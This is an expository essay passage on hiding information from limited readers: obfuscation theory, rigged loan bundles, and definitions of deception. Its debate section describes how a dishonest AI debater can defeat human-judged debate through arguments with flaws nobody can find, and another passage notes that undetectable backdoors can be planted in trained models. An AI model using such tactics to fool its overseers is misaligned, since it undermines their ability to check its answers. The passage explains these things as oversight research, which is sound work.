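*Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) reports that later work reduced the list to three. The list no longer includes LWE but still includes a problem about bilinear maps that a large quantum computer could solve. It is also unclear whether the weaknesses announced on December 5 affect bilinear groups, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which cryptography is involved.

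LWE itself looks sound. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points that are closely related to LWE. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits extra algebraic structure that some schemes add to save time. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which ordinary LWE uses, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them.

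Researchers would therefore like to build iO from LWE alone, but nobody has managed it. The lattice-based attempts assume that LWE remains hard even after the attacker receives certain hints. Hsieh and colleagues report attacks or counterexamples for all earlier assumptions of this type and propose a new one that avoids the known weaknesses. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) calls the existence of iO that is safe from quantum computers the main pressing question in the area.

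No one can yet use iO for a program like the lender's. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write in *Diamond iO* (2025) that it "remains far from practical". They trace much of the inefficiency to an encryption step that recent schemes repeat for every input bit, and propose replacing that step with matrix multiplication. A related project, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits, and its 2026 roadmap lists the work as 10% complete.

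The overhead of obfuscation already affects what researchers can build. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed circuits for a digital signature whose key works only once in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. The scheme is secure only if its programs are obfuscated. In the most efficient construction they cite, the obfuscated program grows slightly faster than linearly with the original, but even that overhead was too much, so they implemented the scheme without obfuscation.

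Software companies routinely scramble their code using informal tricks with no proof of security. These tricks may make it much harder for a human reader to extract information from the code, but the theorems about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) don't apply to them.

### Leaking no more than any equivalent program

Indistinguishability is an odd kind of promise, because it doesn't mention any particular fact that the code will hide. Goldwasser and Rothblum give a definition with a clearer meaning. An obfuscator is *best-possible* if, for every efficient reader L, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for any two programs G₁ and G₂ with the same length and function, no efficient test tells these two results apart:

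L(O(G₁)) and S(G₂)

Any other program of the same length that computes the same function reveals at least as much to a reader as the obfuscated program does.

For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. The main step of the proof starts with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O. The simulator obfuscates G₂ with O and gives the result to L. Since no efficient test can tell O(G₁) from O(G₂), L's output on one must look like its output on the other.

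The guarantee is relative, so a best-possible obfuscator may hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that check input bits in a fixed order and end at yes or no. Every function has exactly one smallest diagram of this kind, and it is easy to find, so an obfuscator that always publishes it is best-possible among diagrams. If the diagram checks a password, the smallest version has a single path to "yes", which reveals the password. The obfuscator hides how the author originally drew the diagram, but not the password, which can be recovered from any such diagram.

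The result is better for programs in general, because under suitable hardness assumptions there are known ways to check a password without revealing it. A best-possible obfuscator must therefore hide the password too, provided that the author first pads the program to the length of an equivalent one that hides it. The author doesn't have to know how the equivalent program works.

This guarantee is nearly the opposite of the cheapest-presentation test, which looks for the version that takes the reader the least effort. An editor who wanted to expose the lender's method would look for the equivalent program that is easiest to understand, while an obfuscator looks for the hardest.

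If Jain and colleagues' assumptions hold, an efficient procedure can make any program as unrevealing as possible, with a proof that it has done so. But those assumptions also imply that one-way functions exist, in which case no efficient procedure can find a nearly shortest presentation for every kind of message. So there is probably no general method for making code as clear as possible.

This matters less when judging a particular author, because an author who runs an obfuscator normally already has a more readable version, like a lender that encrypts a sentence, so a critic doesn't have to search for one. The author may still have had a good reason for not publishing that version, as Alice does with her factoring method.

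Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that this kind of hiding depends on the reader having limited computing power. If an efficient obfuscator could hide the implementation of even simple logical formulas from readers with unlimited computing power, many classes of problems that theorists believe to be different would be the same.

### What running the program can't show

A customer who wants to know what a £10,000 loan will cost can run the lender's obfuscated program and get the answer, £1,250, in a second. The obfuscation doesn't make this fact any harder to find, and in that respect the program is a better disclosure than the terms on page eleven.

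Running the program shows the customer only the results for the inputs they try, though. Suppose it adds £50 to the charge for one particular 64-bit customer number. The line that does this would be obvious in the original source code, but someone who could only run the program might need to try every number, which would take about 585 years at a billion a second. The author could also write the check in the same way as the password check, so that even someone reading the code couldn't find out which number triggers the fee.

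Barak and colleagues define a stronger type, *differing-inputs obfuscation*, for programs like these that have almost the same function. It would guarantee that anyone who can tell the obfuscated versions apart could also find an input on which the programs differ. If nobody can find the number that triggers the fee, nobody could tell the lender's obfuscated program from an obfuscated version without the fee.

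The author's reasons are even harder to recover. Suppose two lenders' programs refuse loans in the same forty postcodes. One programmer chose the postcodes with the highest rates of unpaid loans. The other chose those with the most residents from an ethnic minority, and happened to get the same list. The original source code might show this difference clearly. But the programs compute the same function, so once the lenders have padded them to the same length and applied iO, no efficient test can tell which one was based on ethnicity.

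If the law forbids the effect, a regulator can run either program on a sample of applicants and see whom it refuses. But if legality depends on the purpose, the regulator needs the original source code, the design documents or the emails.

Obfuscation also removes traces that an auditor would want. Goldwasser and Rothblum list embarrassing comments and signs of bugs among the things software companies would like to strip out. They also found a theoretical case where stripping fails. In this case, all programs can call an ideal random function, and readers can see the calls. A program checks a password by joining the user's guess to a serial number, calling the function on the result and comparing the output with a stored value. The obfuscator is given only the stored value, not the password, so its version still has to make calls that include the serial number. Readers can therefore see that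 number, even though it has nothing to do with what the program does. Ordinary programs don't have this ideal function, and Jain and colleagues' theorem applies to them.

Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of trained models, whoever trains the model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect. The designer of a financial product may be able to hide information about its assets in a similar way.

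### Why a contract is different

The theory works for programs because people can use a program without understanding it. The computer follows the code and gives the customer the answer. A borrower who has only the terms on page eleven must work through them personally, so scrambling the wording would make the answer harder to get. A lender therefore can't make a contract as unreadable as obfuscated code and keep it fully usable, unless it also supplies a calculator.

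A contract also doesn't have an exact function. The list of questions from the cheapest-presentation test could be used instead, but courts and customers also respond to the wording. "You may repay early" and "We do not prevent early repayment" may give the same answer to every question on the list, yet a borrower could reasonably think that only the first promises something. Putting "1% a month" in large type changes what people believe without changing what they owe. A rewrite could therefore mislead customers even if it met a cryptographer's standard for being the same program.

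## When planted difficulty looks the same as innocent difficulty

Suppose the lender bundles its loans into products, sells them to investors, and publishes exactly which loans are in each one. The products pay out of whatever the borrowers repay. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that the lender can still cheat. If a certain problem about graphs is hard, investors cannot feasibly tell a rigged set of products from an honest one by inspecting the published list.

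### Bad loans in a public list

The products are a simple kind of *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). The lender sorts its loans into classes of similar borrowers, such as people in the same county with similar credit scores, and each product contains loans from many classes. To keep the mathematics simple, Arora and colleagues assume that loans in a good class default half the time and loans in a bad class, or "lemon", always default. The lender knows which classes are lemons, but investors know only roughly how many there might be.

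Each product makes one fixed payment unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing. In a product with 10,000 good loans, about 5,000 will default, with a standard deviation of 50. If the product pays unless more than 5,150 default, it fails about one time in a thousand. If just 600 of the loans (6%) are lemons instead, all 600 default, along with about half of the other 9,400. That makes about 5,300 defaults, so the product almost certainly fails.

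Suppose the lender has 1,000 such products and 100,000 classes of 100 loans each, and 600 of the classes are lemons. If it assigns loans to products at random, each product gets about 60 loans from lemon classes, and about eight products fail. If it instead puts 600 lemon loans into each of 100 products and none into the rest, nearly all of those 100 fail. The loans are the same in both cases, but the lender keeps whatever the products don't pay out, so it gains from concentrating the lemons.

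Arora and colleagues treat the published list as a graph, with a dot for each product and each class, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. Concentrated lemons form a *dense subgraph*, a group of products and a group of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. They call the overloaded products a "booby trap".

An investor with unlimited computing power can rule out a trap without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking that no set of 600 classes is over-represented in any group of 100 products. This check would rarely raise a false alarm, because random assignment almost never produces a dense subgraph like this. But checking every set is infeasible in practice, because there are more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of them.

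The trap in this example is crude enough to detect without that search. Any two rigged products share about 1,490 classes, while two randomly filled products share about 1,000, give or take 30, so a computer could quickly find the rigged ones by comparing all half a million pairs. A careful lender would therefore spread the trap over more lemon classes and rig fewer products.

### How subtle the trap has to be

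Let N be the number of classes, M the number of products and D the number of loans in each. Arora and colleagues compare two ways of producing the list:

- R: every product takes its loans from D classes chosen at random.
- P: the seller secretly picks 2n classes and m products at random. Each of the m products takes d of its loans from the secret classes and the other D − d at random. The remaining products take slightly fewer loans from the secret classes, so that those classes don't appear unusually often in the list as a whole.

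Their *densest subgraph assumption* is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell R from P if d is around √D, n and m are somewhat larger than √N and √M, and

(md²/n)² ≪ MD²/N

This last condition hides one sign of a trap. Rigged products share pairs of classes more often than other products do, and the condition keeps the number of extra shared pairs within the range of chance variation.

The loss from lemons is the difference between what the products pay on average when there are none and what they pay when there are 2n lemon classes, placed as harmfully as the seller can get away with. A good class pays half a unit on average, so an investor who bought all the loans directly would lose n. For the all-or-nothing products, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the losses are:

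- with an investor of unlimited computing power, n × N/(M√D)
- with an investor limited to polynomial time, n × √(N/M)

Arora and colleagues choose sizes that make the unlimited investor's loss grow more slowly than n and the limited investor's loss grow faster. With a million classes and 100,000 products of 10,000 loans each, the losses are about n/10 and 3n. Bundling therefore protects the unlimited investor from most of the damage but triples it for the limited one. The limited investor can lose more than the lemons are worth because a few hundred lemons can wipe out the payment from thousands of good loans.

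The result is weaker for products that lose value gradually. In the more common *tranched* CDO, the seller absorbs losses up to a threshold and the investor bears only those above it. One default can cost the investor no more than one loan, so the total loss can't exceed n. With the same numbers, the loss is about n/1,000 for the unlimited investor and n/30 for the limited one. Computing power still matters, but bundling helps both investors. Arora and colleagues argue that insurance on such portfolios behaves more like the all-or-nothing kind in practice, since even a small loss can set off downgrades and lawsuits. Products built out of all-or-nothing products are much worse, because a limited investor can lose almost the entire payout.

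### Honest sellers pay too

Investors who can't rule out a trap have to assume there is one, which hurts honest sellers. Consider an example from Arora and colleagues, scaled here to a portfolio that would be worth £100 million without lemons. Investors know that up to 20% of the classes may be lemons. In fact 10% are, so the portfolio is worth £90 million. The seller needs cash and values £1 of loans at only 90p, so it loses £9 million if it sells nothing. It can show confidence in its products by keeping a share of them, but that also leaves it short of cash.

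| What the seller offers | Loss to the seller |
|---|---|
| The loans themselves | £6.23 million |
| One tranched product containing all the loans | £1.00 million |
| Many all-or-nothing products, unlimited investors | £2.34 million |
| Many all-or-nothing products, limited investors | £8.54 million |
| Nothing | £9.00 million |

With limited investors, the seller does worse than if it had never bundled the loans and hardly better than if it had kept them. The figures for many products depend on how low investors think the value could be, which Arora and colleagues assume is £75 million for the unlimited investors and £60 million for the limited ones. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size in real markets.

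An honest seller would like to prove that its list contains no trap, as a car dealer offers a warranty, but theorists believe there is no simple way to prove that a graph has no dense subgraph. Investors cannot always settle the matter later either. In the simple model, the defaults would identify the lemons, because a good class of 100 loans would almost never default completely. But in a plainer account of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* for a computing magazine, Arora and colleagues report that for some choices of numbers, investors could see that they had lost money and still be unable to prove that anyone had rigged the products.

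### Whether the assumption still stands

Nobody appears to have refuted the 2012 assumption about planted dense subgraphs, although AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none concerns planted dense subgraphs. That month, *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (2026) still used a closely related assumption as evidence that a network design problem is hard. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based public-key encryption partly on the hardness of finding a planted *clique*, a group in which every pair is linked. An efficient method for all NP problems would defeat all these assumptions, but P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears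 the Crown* (2026).

The positive evidence for the assumption is thinner. Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph*, proved that a powerful family of algorithms can't find planted dense subgraphs in the range where theorists expect the problem to be hard. Their proof covers planted groups of up to about √n of a graph's n dots. Arora and colleagues assume that larger groups stay hidden too, but Jones and colleagues note that some algorithms beat the predicted limit for groups above √n. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) covers larger groups, but it gives evidence only about methods based on low-degree polynomials. Theorists often took the failure of those methods as a sign that every efficient method would fail, but *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 refutation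 of one form of that conjecture.

Arora and colleagues say they chose almost the strongest version of the assumption that was consistent with the algorithms of the time. A better algorithm would therefore limit how large a trap can be, which would reduce the loss they calculate but not necessarily eliminate it. The theory is also asymptotic, like the polynomial-time standard. As the crude trap illustrates, it doesn't show that a particular list of a few hundred products is hard to check.

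### Requiring a safe list

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) proposes telling the seller which graph to use. The seller still decides which of its classes goes on which dot, so it can put the lemons wherever it likes. But the lines are fixed in advance, and the graph provably has no dense part.

The graph is an *expander*, in which every small set of classes is connected to many different products. Suppose each class supplies ten products, and any set of up to 100 classes supplies at least nine times as many different products as it has classes. If 100 classes are lemons, they have 1,000 connections to at least 900 different products. That leaves at most 100 extra connections, so at most 100 of those products can contain more than one lemon. At least 800 therefore contain exactly one, which does little harm to a product with many loans. This is true wherever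 the seller puts the lemons, so the seller gains little by placing them carefully.

Zuckerman splits the loss from lemons into two parts. The *unavoidable* part is what investors would lose if an honest seller placed the lemons at random, and the *cost of dishonest placement* is what strategic placement adds. If every loan is a lemon, the loss is huge, but none of it comes from dishonest placement. The split resembles the one between irreducible and excess cost, except that it measures money instead of reading time. In the example, the cost of dishonest placement is at most 20% of a simple upper limit, which assumes that every line to a lemon costs investors the full difference between a good loan and a lemon. With the best known graphs, that percentage approaches zero as the graph grows.

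The proposal works because investors no longer have to search for a dense part, which may be infeasible in an arbitrary graph. Mathematicians can build one particular graph and prove once that it has no dense part, and each investor then only has to compare the seller's list with the required one, line by line. The list in the earlier example has 10 million entries, which a laptop can compare in seconds.

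Zuckerman considers simpler ways to stop the seller from choosing. The seller could fill the products using a scrambled version of the current time, but it could try many different times, or rename its loans, until it found a profitable arrangement. The digits of π would leave it less choice, but nobody has proved that they produce a safe list. Most random graphs are better expanders than the ones Zuckerman uses, but it is difficult to certify that any given one is good.

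The guarantee holds only if the number of lemon classes multiplied by the number of products each supplies is smaller than the total number of products, so it fails if lemons are very common. Sellers also lose some freedom to design products, for example for investors who want only farm loans. Honest sellers may accept this restriction voluntarily because investors would otherwise assume the worst, and a regulator could require it if they don't.

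Arora and colleagues suggest changing the payment rule instead. The payout of their all-or-nothing product depends on the total number of defaults, and a seller can noticeably shift a total of D defaults by fixing only about √D of them. With a less sensitive rule, the seller would need so many lemons in each rigged product that known algorithms could detect the rigging.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

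Researchers who want to check the work of AI systems face a similar problem. In *AI debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The defender breaks the answer into smaller claims, the attacker disputes one, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The method is meant to let a person judge answers that are too complicated to check in full.

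In 2020, Barnes described a way for a dishonest defender to win, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose the defender claims that N, a 600-digit product of two primes, is prime. The defender divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. The attacker can run a fast test showing that N isn't prime, so it knows at least one of these claims is false, but finding which one could require factoring N. If the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any range, the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of disputing the claim about that factor's range.

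The judge could run the fast test too, but most questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't side with an attacker just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because an attacker could say that about a sound argument with a thousand steps. The defender doesn't know where the false claim is either, so its argument can contain an unfindable error that nobody hid. The dishonest lender, in contrast, knows exactly where its lemons are.

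Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments. Their solution, first published in 2025, changes what the attacker has to do. The defender, Alice, still breaks the answer into smaller claims. The attacker, Bob, gives a probability for each claim, and Alice then has to choose one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

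For the claim about N, Bob can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Those probabilities are consistent with exactly one false claim, so they don't support the conclusion that N is prime. To defend her argument, Alice would have to find ranges where Bob's probability is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably fault, using not much more computation than she does.

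The drawback is that Alice can lose even when she is right. Suppose N really were prime and she argued for it through the same 1,000 ranges. If Bob couldn't search the ranges, he would give the same 99.9%, and she would lose again. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an argument that meets a *stability* condition, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. She needs only one such argument, even if most of the possible arguments for her answer are unstable. If she has none, the method rejects her answer even if it is true.

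The stability condition protects only honest defenders. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice without it, but only on average over many questions, and he may have to tailor his strategy to hers. An earlier version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability through conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses the probability of each smaller claim on its own.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed some of these limits. In its method, Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the claims to dispute.

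They give the example of an assumption that a judge will accept if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

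Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, the *fractional block sensitivity*, which is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers. Bob can always pick a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. If claims are broken down again over d rounds, his chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so about 300 repetitions are enough to catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

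This method covers the same class of problems as the earlier one, but it works for every individual question, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about human judgement only by questioning the judge needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. So even a better-designed debate of this kind can't check very sensitive arguments with only a few questions.

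### Rules that see only the message

The same limit applies to both subjects. If planted and innocent messages are computationally indistinguishable, any efficient rule that looks only at the message flags both kinds about equally often. A rule that catches 90% of rigged portfolios also flags about 90% of honest ones. If one seller in twenty is dishonest, about one in twenty of the sellers it flags will be dishonest, which is no better than picking sellers at random. More computers or better software won't help as long as the rule stays efficient and the hardness assumption holds.

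An investor with unlimited computing power could find the trap in a portfolio, but an investor with realistic computing power can't. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't distinguish the two senders who both publish "N is not prime", because their messages are identical. Most disclosures aren't like either case. An editor can show that a phone contract is needlessly hard to read by rewriting it, and no theorem rules this out.

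The hard part is finding the right set of classes, and evidence about the sender can make that easy. Suppose a regulator obtains the lender's internal credit ratings, dated before it filled the products, that rate 600 classes as hopeless. The regulator can then count how many loans from those classes each product contains. Random assignment would give about 60 and rarely more than 90, so 100 products with 600 each would stand out.

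In a real case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller, who profits when prices fall, to pick particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. According to the magazine account by Arora and colleagues, two banks that bought parts of Abacus didn't know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and lost almost $1 billion within a few months.

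Arora and colleagues show that, in their model, a seller can gain by rigging its products even when it keeps the riskiest part, which bears the first losses. Investors often take comfort when a seller keeps that part.

Limits on form don't require any evidence about the sender. Zuckerman's graph and the debate rules both exclude certain forms of message, including innocent ones, such as an honest portfolio that uses a different graph or a true conclusion with only delicate arguments behind it. The exclusion is easier to justify when the sender could have used a permitted form with little effort. It also requires some reason to think that the permitted form can't hide the same thing. Zuckerman can prove this for graphs, but nobody can prove it for contracts in English.

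For a loan, the simplest such limit is a rule that the lender must state the total interest in one sentence on the first page. A borrower can see whether the sentence is there, and nobody has to argue about why the rest of the contract is so long. But a variable-rate loan has no single total, so the rule would have to specify an assumed rate. If it exempted these loans, a lender could avoid stating the total by making its rates variable.

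## Putting a limited reader into definitions of deception

A rule that the total interest must appear on the first page works without anyone deciding whether the lender meant to deceive. But accusing the lender of deception requires a definition, and philosophers and economists wrote most definitions with lies in mind. Suppose again that the lender encrypts the sentence stating the £1,250 and hands it over with the public key. Everything in the message is true, and the charge can in principle be worked out from it, but the borrower can't read it. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition and on how much work it assumes the borrower can do.

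### A false belief caused on purpose

On one traditional view, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false that you don't believe yourself. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli) turned this view into a definition that a computer can check. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition and applies it to small games. It represents each game as a *structural causal game*, a graph whose nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what causes what, and what each player sees when deciding.

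In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent gains by attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, because a weak one would rather lose 1 point by defending than 2 by being attacked.

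The definition of deception in this game depends on belief and intention. A player *believes* a statement if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if they had observed it to be false. The opponent believes that the signaller is strong because it holds back, as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and would attack if it had seen a weak one. A player *intends* an outcome if that outcome is the reason for choosing one policy over a particular alternative. To test this, we suppose the outcome is guaranteed and check whether the alternative would then be at least as good for the player. A weak signaller would be willing to retreat if nobody ever attacked, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. One player *deceives* another about a statement if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the statement,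 and the first doesn't believe it.

Under this definition, a borrower who receives the ciphertext can hold a false belief about the charge without having formed an opinion about it, because belief depends on behaviour. Suppose they take a smaller loan while they look for advice, which they wouldn't do if they knew the loan was cheap or if they knew it was expensive. They then believe neither, and the lender hasn't deceived them. Now suppose they can only sign or walk away, and they sign because most loans are cheap. They act as they would if they had seen that this one was cheap, so if it is expensive, they hold a false belief. The opponent in the war game is in the same position, because it learns nothing from a signaller that always defends. So a merely ignorant reader falls outside the definition only if they have some way to act on their doubt.

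Almost every game-theoretic account has another difficulty. An arrow from the lender's message to the borrower's decision lets the borrower use any rule for turning one into the other, including one that decrypts the message. A borrower who plays their best response will decrypt it, so in equilibrium the ciphertext informs them as well as a plain sentence would, and sending it does not count as deception. To avoid this result, we have to restrict the borrower to the rules in some reader class, or reduce their payoff according to how much computation they do.

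### Worse beliefs than another message would have given

The economist Joel Sobel doesn't require a false belief at all. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares what the reader believes after the message with what they would have believed after another message that the sender could have sent. Write μ(· | m) for the reader's beliefs after message m. When the truth is θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the reader would give θ some probability, such that

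μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

for some p below 1 and some belief ρ that rules out the truth. In words, m leaves the reader with the beliefs that n would have given them, diluted with completely wrong ones.

If the borrower thinks eight charges are equally likely, the plain sentence would make them certain that the charge is £1,250, while the ciphertext leaves them thinking that £1,250 has a one in eight chance of being right. Their beliefs after seeing the ciphertext are a mixture of one part certainty in £1,250 and seven parts belief spread evenly over the seven wrong charges. So the ciphertext is deceptive, even though the borrower never believed anything false.

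Comparing a message with the other available messages also avoids calling a sender deceptive just because the subject is hard. The pension guide doesn't deceive members who will spend only an hour on it, because the specialist's 290-minute version would have left them with the same beliefs.

Sobel shows that a reader whose beliefs don't depend on the message can't be deceived. Under the definition, this has an odd consequence. If a lender's documents have been so bad for so long that customers ignore everything it sends, even a plain sentence wouldn't change their beliefs, so the lender can keep sending ciphertexts without deceiving anyone.

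This definition is also very broad. Sobel points out that it makes telling part of the truth deceptive whenever telling all of it was feasible, so a lender that openly declines to state the interest counts as deceptive, just like one that misleads. We could instead compare the reader's beliefs with those they held before the message. The ciphertext would then not be deceptive, because it leaves the borrower no worse informed, but terms that lead a hurried borrower from a rough idea of the interest to a confident £2,400 still would be. Sobel rejects this alternative partly because a sender might then have no way to avoid deceiving.

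Sobel separates harm from deception. A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the reader to a better decision, so a borrower who would have signed anyway may be deceived without being damaged. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deception require a material effect on the consumer, so they are closer to Sobel's idea of damage.

This definition needs two changes to work for a limited reader. First, the reader's beliefs can't come from Bayes's rule alone. The lender would send this particular ciphertext only if the charge were £1,250, so a perfect reasoner who received it would be certain of the charge and wouldn't be deceived. Sobel's definition allows for other beliefs, so we can use those of a borrower who has two minutes to work out the charge.

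The language also needs more than one way to state the same fact. Sobel assumes exactly one message for each meaning and sets aside the case of two. This simplifies the model, but it removes the difference between the page-eleven terms and a plain sentence, which have the same meaning and differ only in how much effort it takes to extract.

Sobel discusses an extension that comes close to supplying this difference, in which the reader receives a message that may differ at random from the one sent. The borrower with one minute judges correctly whether the interest exceeds £1,000 on 60% of contracts and is 60% confident in each answer. On average they give the truth a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, while a plain sentence would have taken them to 100%. But a reader can choose to spend more time on a difficult document, and has no such control over random noise.

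### What a reader will pay to know

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) puts that decision into game theory. In one game, you see a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give up and take $1. If you answer, you get $2 if you are right and lose $1,000 if you are wrong. Ordinary game theory ignores the effort of computation, so it implies that you should always work out the answer, however long the number is. But most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough.

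In Halpern and Pass's games, players choose programs, and their payoffs depend on both what the programs do and how much work they take on the given input. A reader's payoff can then be the value of their decision minus a penalty for the effort of reading, so staying ignorant may be their best response.

Some standard results fail in these games. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if choosing at random takes extra computation. A player facing an opponent who picks evenly at random wins just as often by always playing rock, which takes less computation, but then the opponent should always play paper. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, such as when choosing at random takes no extra computation. Their basic model also assumes that players know how much work every program takes and that choosing among programs takes no work. Modelling a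 borrower who can't tell whether page eleven will take one minute or thirty requires a version in which that time is uncertain.

Messages that would otherwise seem empty can also have value when computation takes effort. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives the example of learning the first 20 digits of a combination, and defines a "value of conversation" as the benefit of learning a better algorithm. By that measure, the hint that 8051 is 8100 − 49 has value, although it tells an ideal reasoner nothing new. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) also allows a person to be wrong about whether a number is prime, which the standard account of knowledge rules out.

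Suppose a buyer gains 6 from a good product and loses 4 from a bad one, and thinks the two are equally likely. Buying blind is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Reading the documents first lets them buy only if the product is good, which is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, minus the cost of reading. So they will read if reading costs less than 2.

Suppose the seller earns the same amount on every sale and chooses the format of its documents before it knows how good the product is. If buyers read the documents, half of them buy. Buyers get 3 on average if reading takes no effort and 1 if they buy without reading. If the seller makes the effort of reading outweigh that gain of 2, nobody reads and everyone buys, and the documents can still be entirely true.

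It isn't clear that the seller has deceived anyone here, since the buyer knows that half the products are bad and may know exactly why the documents are so long. But under the behavioural definition of belief, the seller has deceived anyone who buys a bad product, because that buyer acts as though they had seen that it was good. Sobel's definition also counts this as deception, because easier documents would have corrected the buyer's beliefs.

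### How difficult a seller should be

In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), the buyer chooses how much to learn, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty removed, measured by entropy. The seller sets the cost per unit of learning, again without knowing the quality. If the buyer gains B from a good product and loses C from a bad one, they buy without learning anything when the chance of a good product is above C/(B + C). With our numbers this threshold is 4/10, so at even odds the seller makes learning as costly as possible.

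The result is more surprising if only 30% of products are good. Nobody then buys without learning about the product, so total obfuscation sells nothing, while free learning sells to 300 buyers in every 1,000. Linhares and Monte's formulas imply that the seller does best with an intermediate learning cost, which sells to about 310. These buyers get about 277 of the 300 good products and 33 bad ones. Buyers still make mistakes, but they lean towards buying because they lose more by missing a good product than by buying a bad one.

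Ten extra sales in 1,000 is a small gain compared with what a seller could achieve by choosing what to reveal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell the reader, who knows the rule. Here the seller could recommend all 300 good products and 450 of the 700 bad ones. A recommended product would then be good 40% of the time, just enough to persuade the buyer, so the seller would make 750 sales. This method requires buyers to trust the seller's rule, which making information difficult to extract does not.

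Linhares and Monte also show that increasing the loss from a bad purchase can help buyers. Suppose half of products are good, and a returns policy limits the loss from a bad one to 4. If the seller drops the policy and the loss rises to 7, buying without reading the documents yields an average of −0.5. The seller then does best by making its documents easy to read, and the buyer's average gain rises from 1 to 3. Requiring more disclosure might not have this effect, because the seller could comply by adding pointless information.

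Frey and Ethayarajh adapt Bayesian persuasion to a reader who can use only the methods in a fixed class. They assume that sender and reader both score an outcome by the log of the probability the reader gives to the answer the sender wants. Under this assumption, the presentation with the most usable information about that answer also gives the reader the best achievable score. Both quantities depend on the presentation only through H_V(Y|X), so they rise and fall together.

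This result assumes that the sender and reader want the same thing, so it doesn't apply directly to the buyer's game, where the seller wants a sale. But if a sender wants the reader's forecast to be as bad as possible and may send only true and complete messages, then by the same algebra the sender should pick the message with the least usable information. For a reader without the key, that could be a ciphertext.

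### Difficulty as bad news

So far the seller hasn't known the quality when choosing how difficult to make its documents, so the buyer can't learn anything about quality from their difficulty. If the seller does know, a sceptical buyer can learn something from it.

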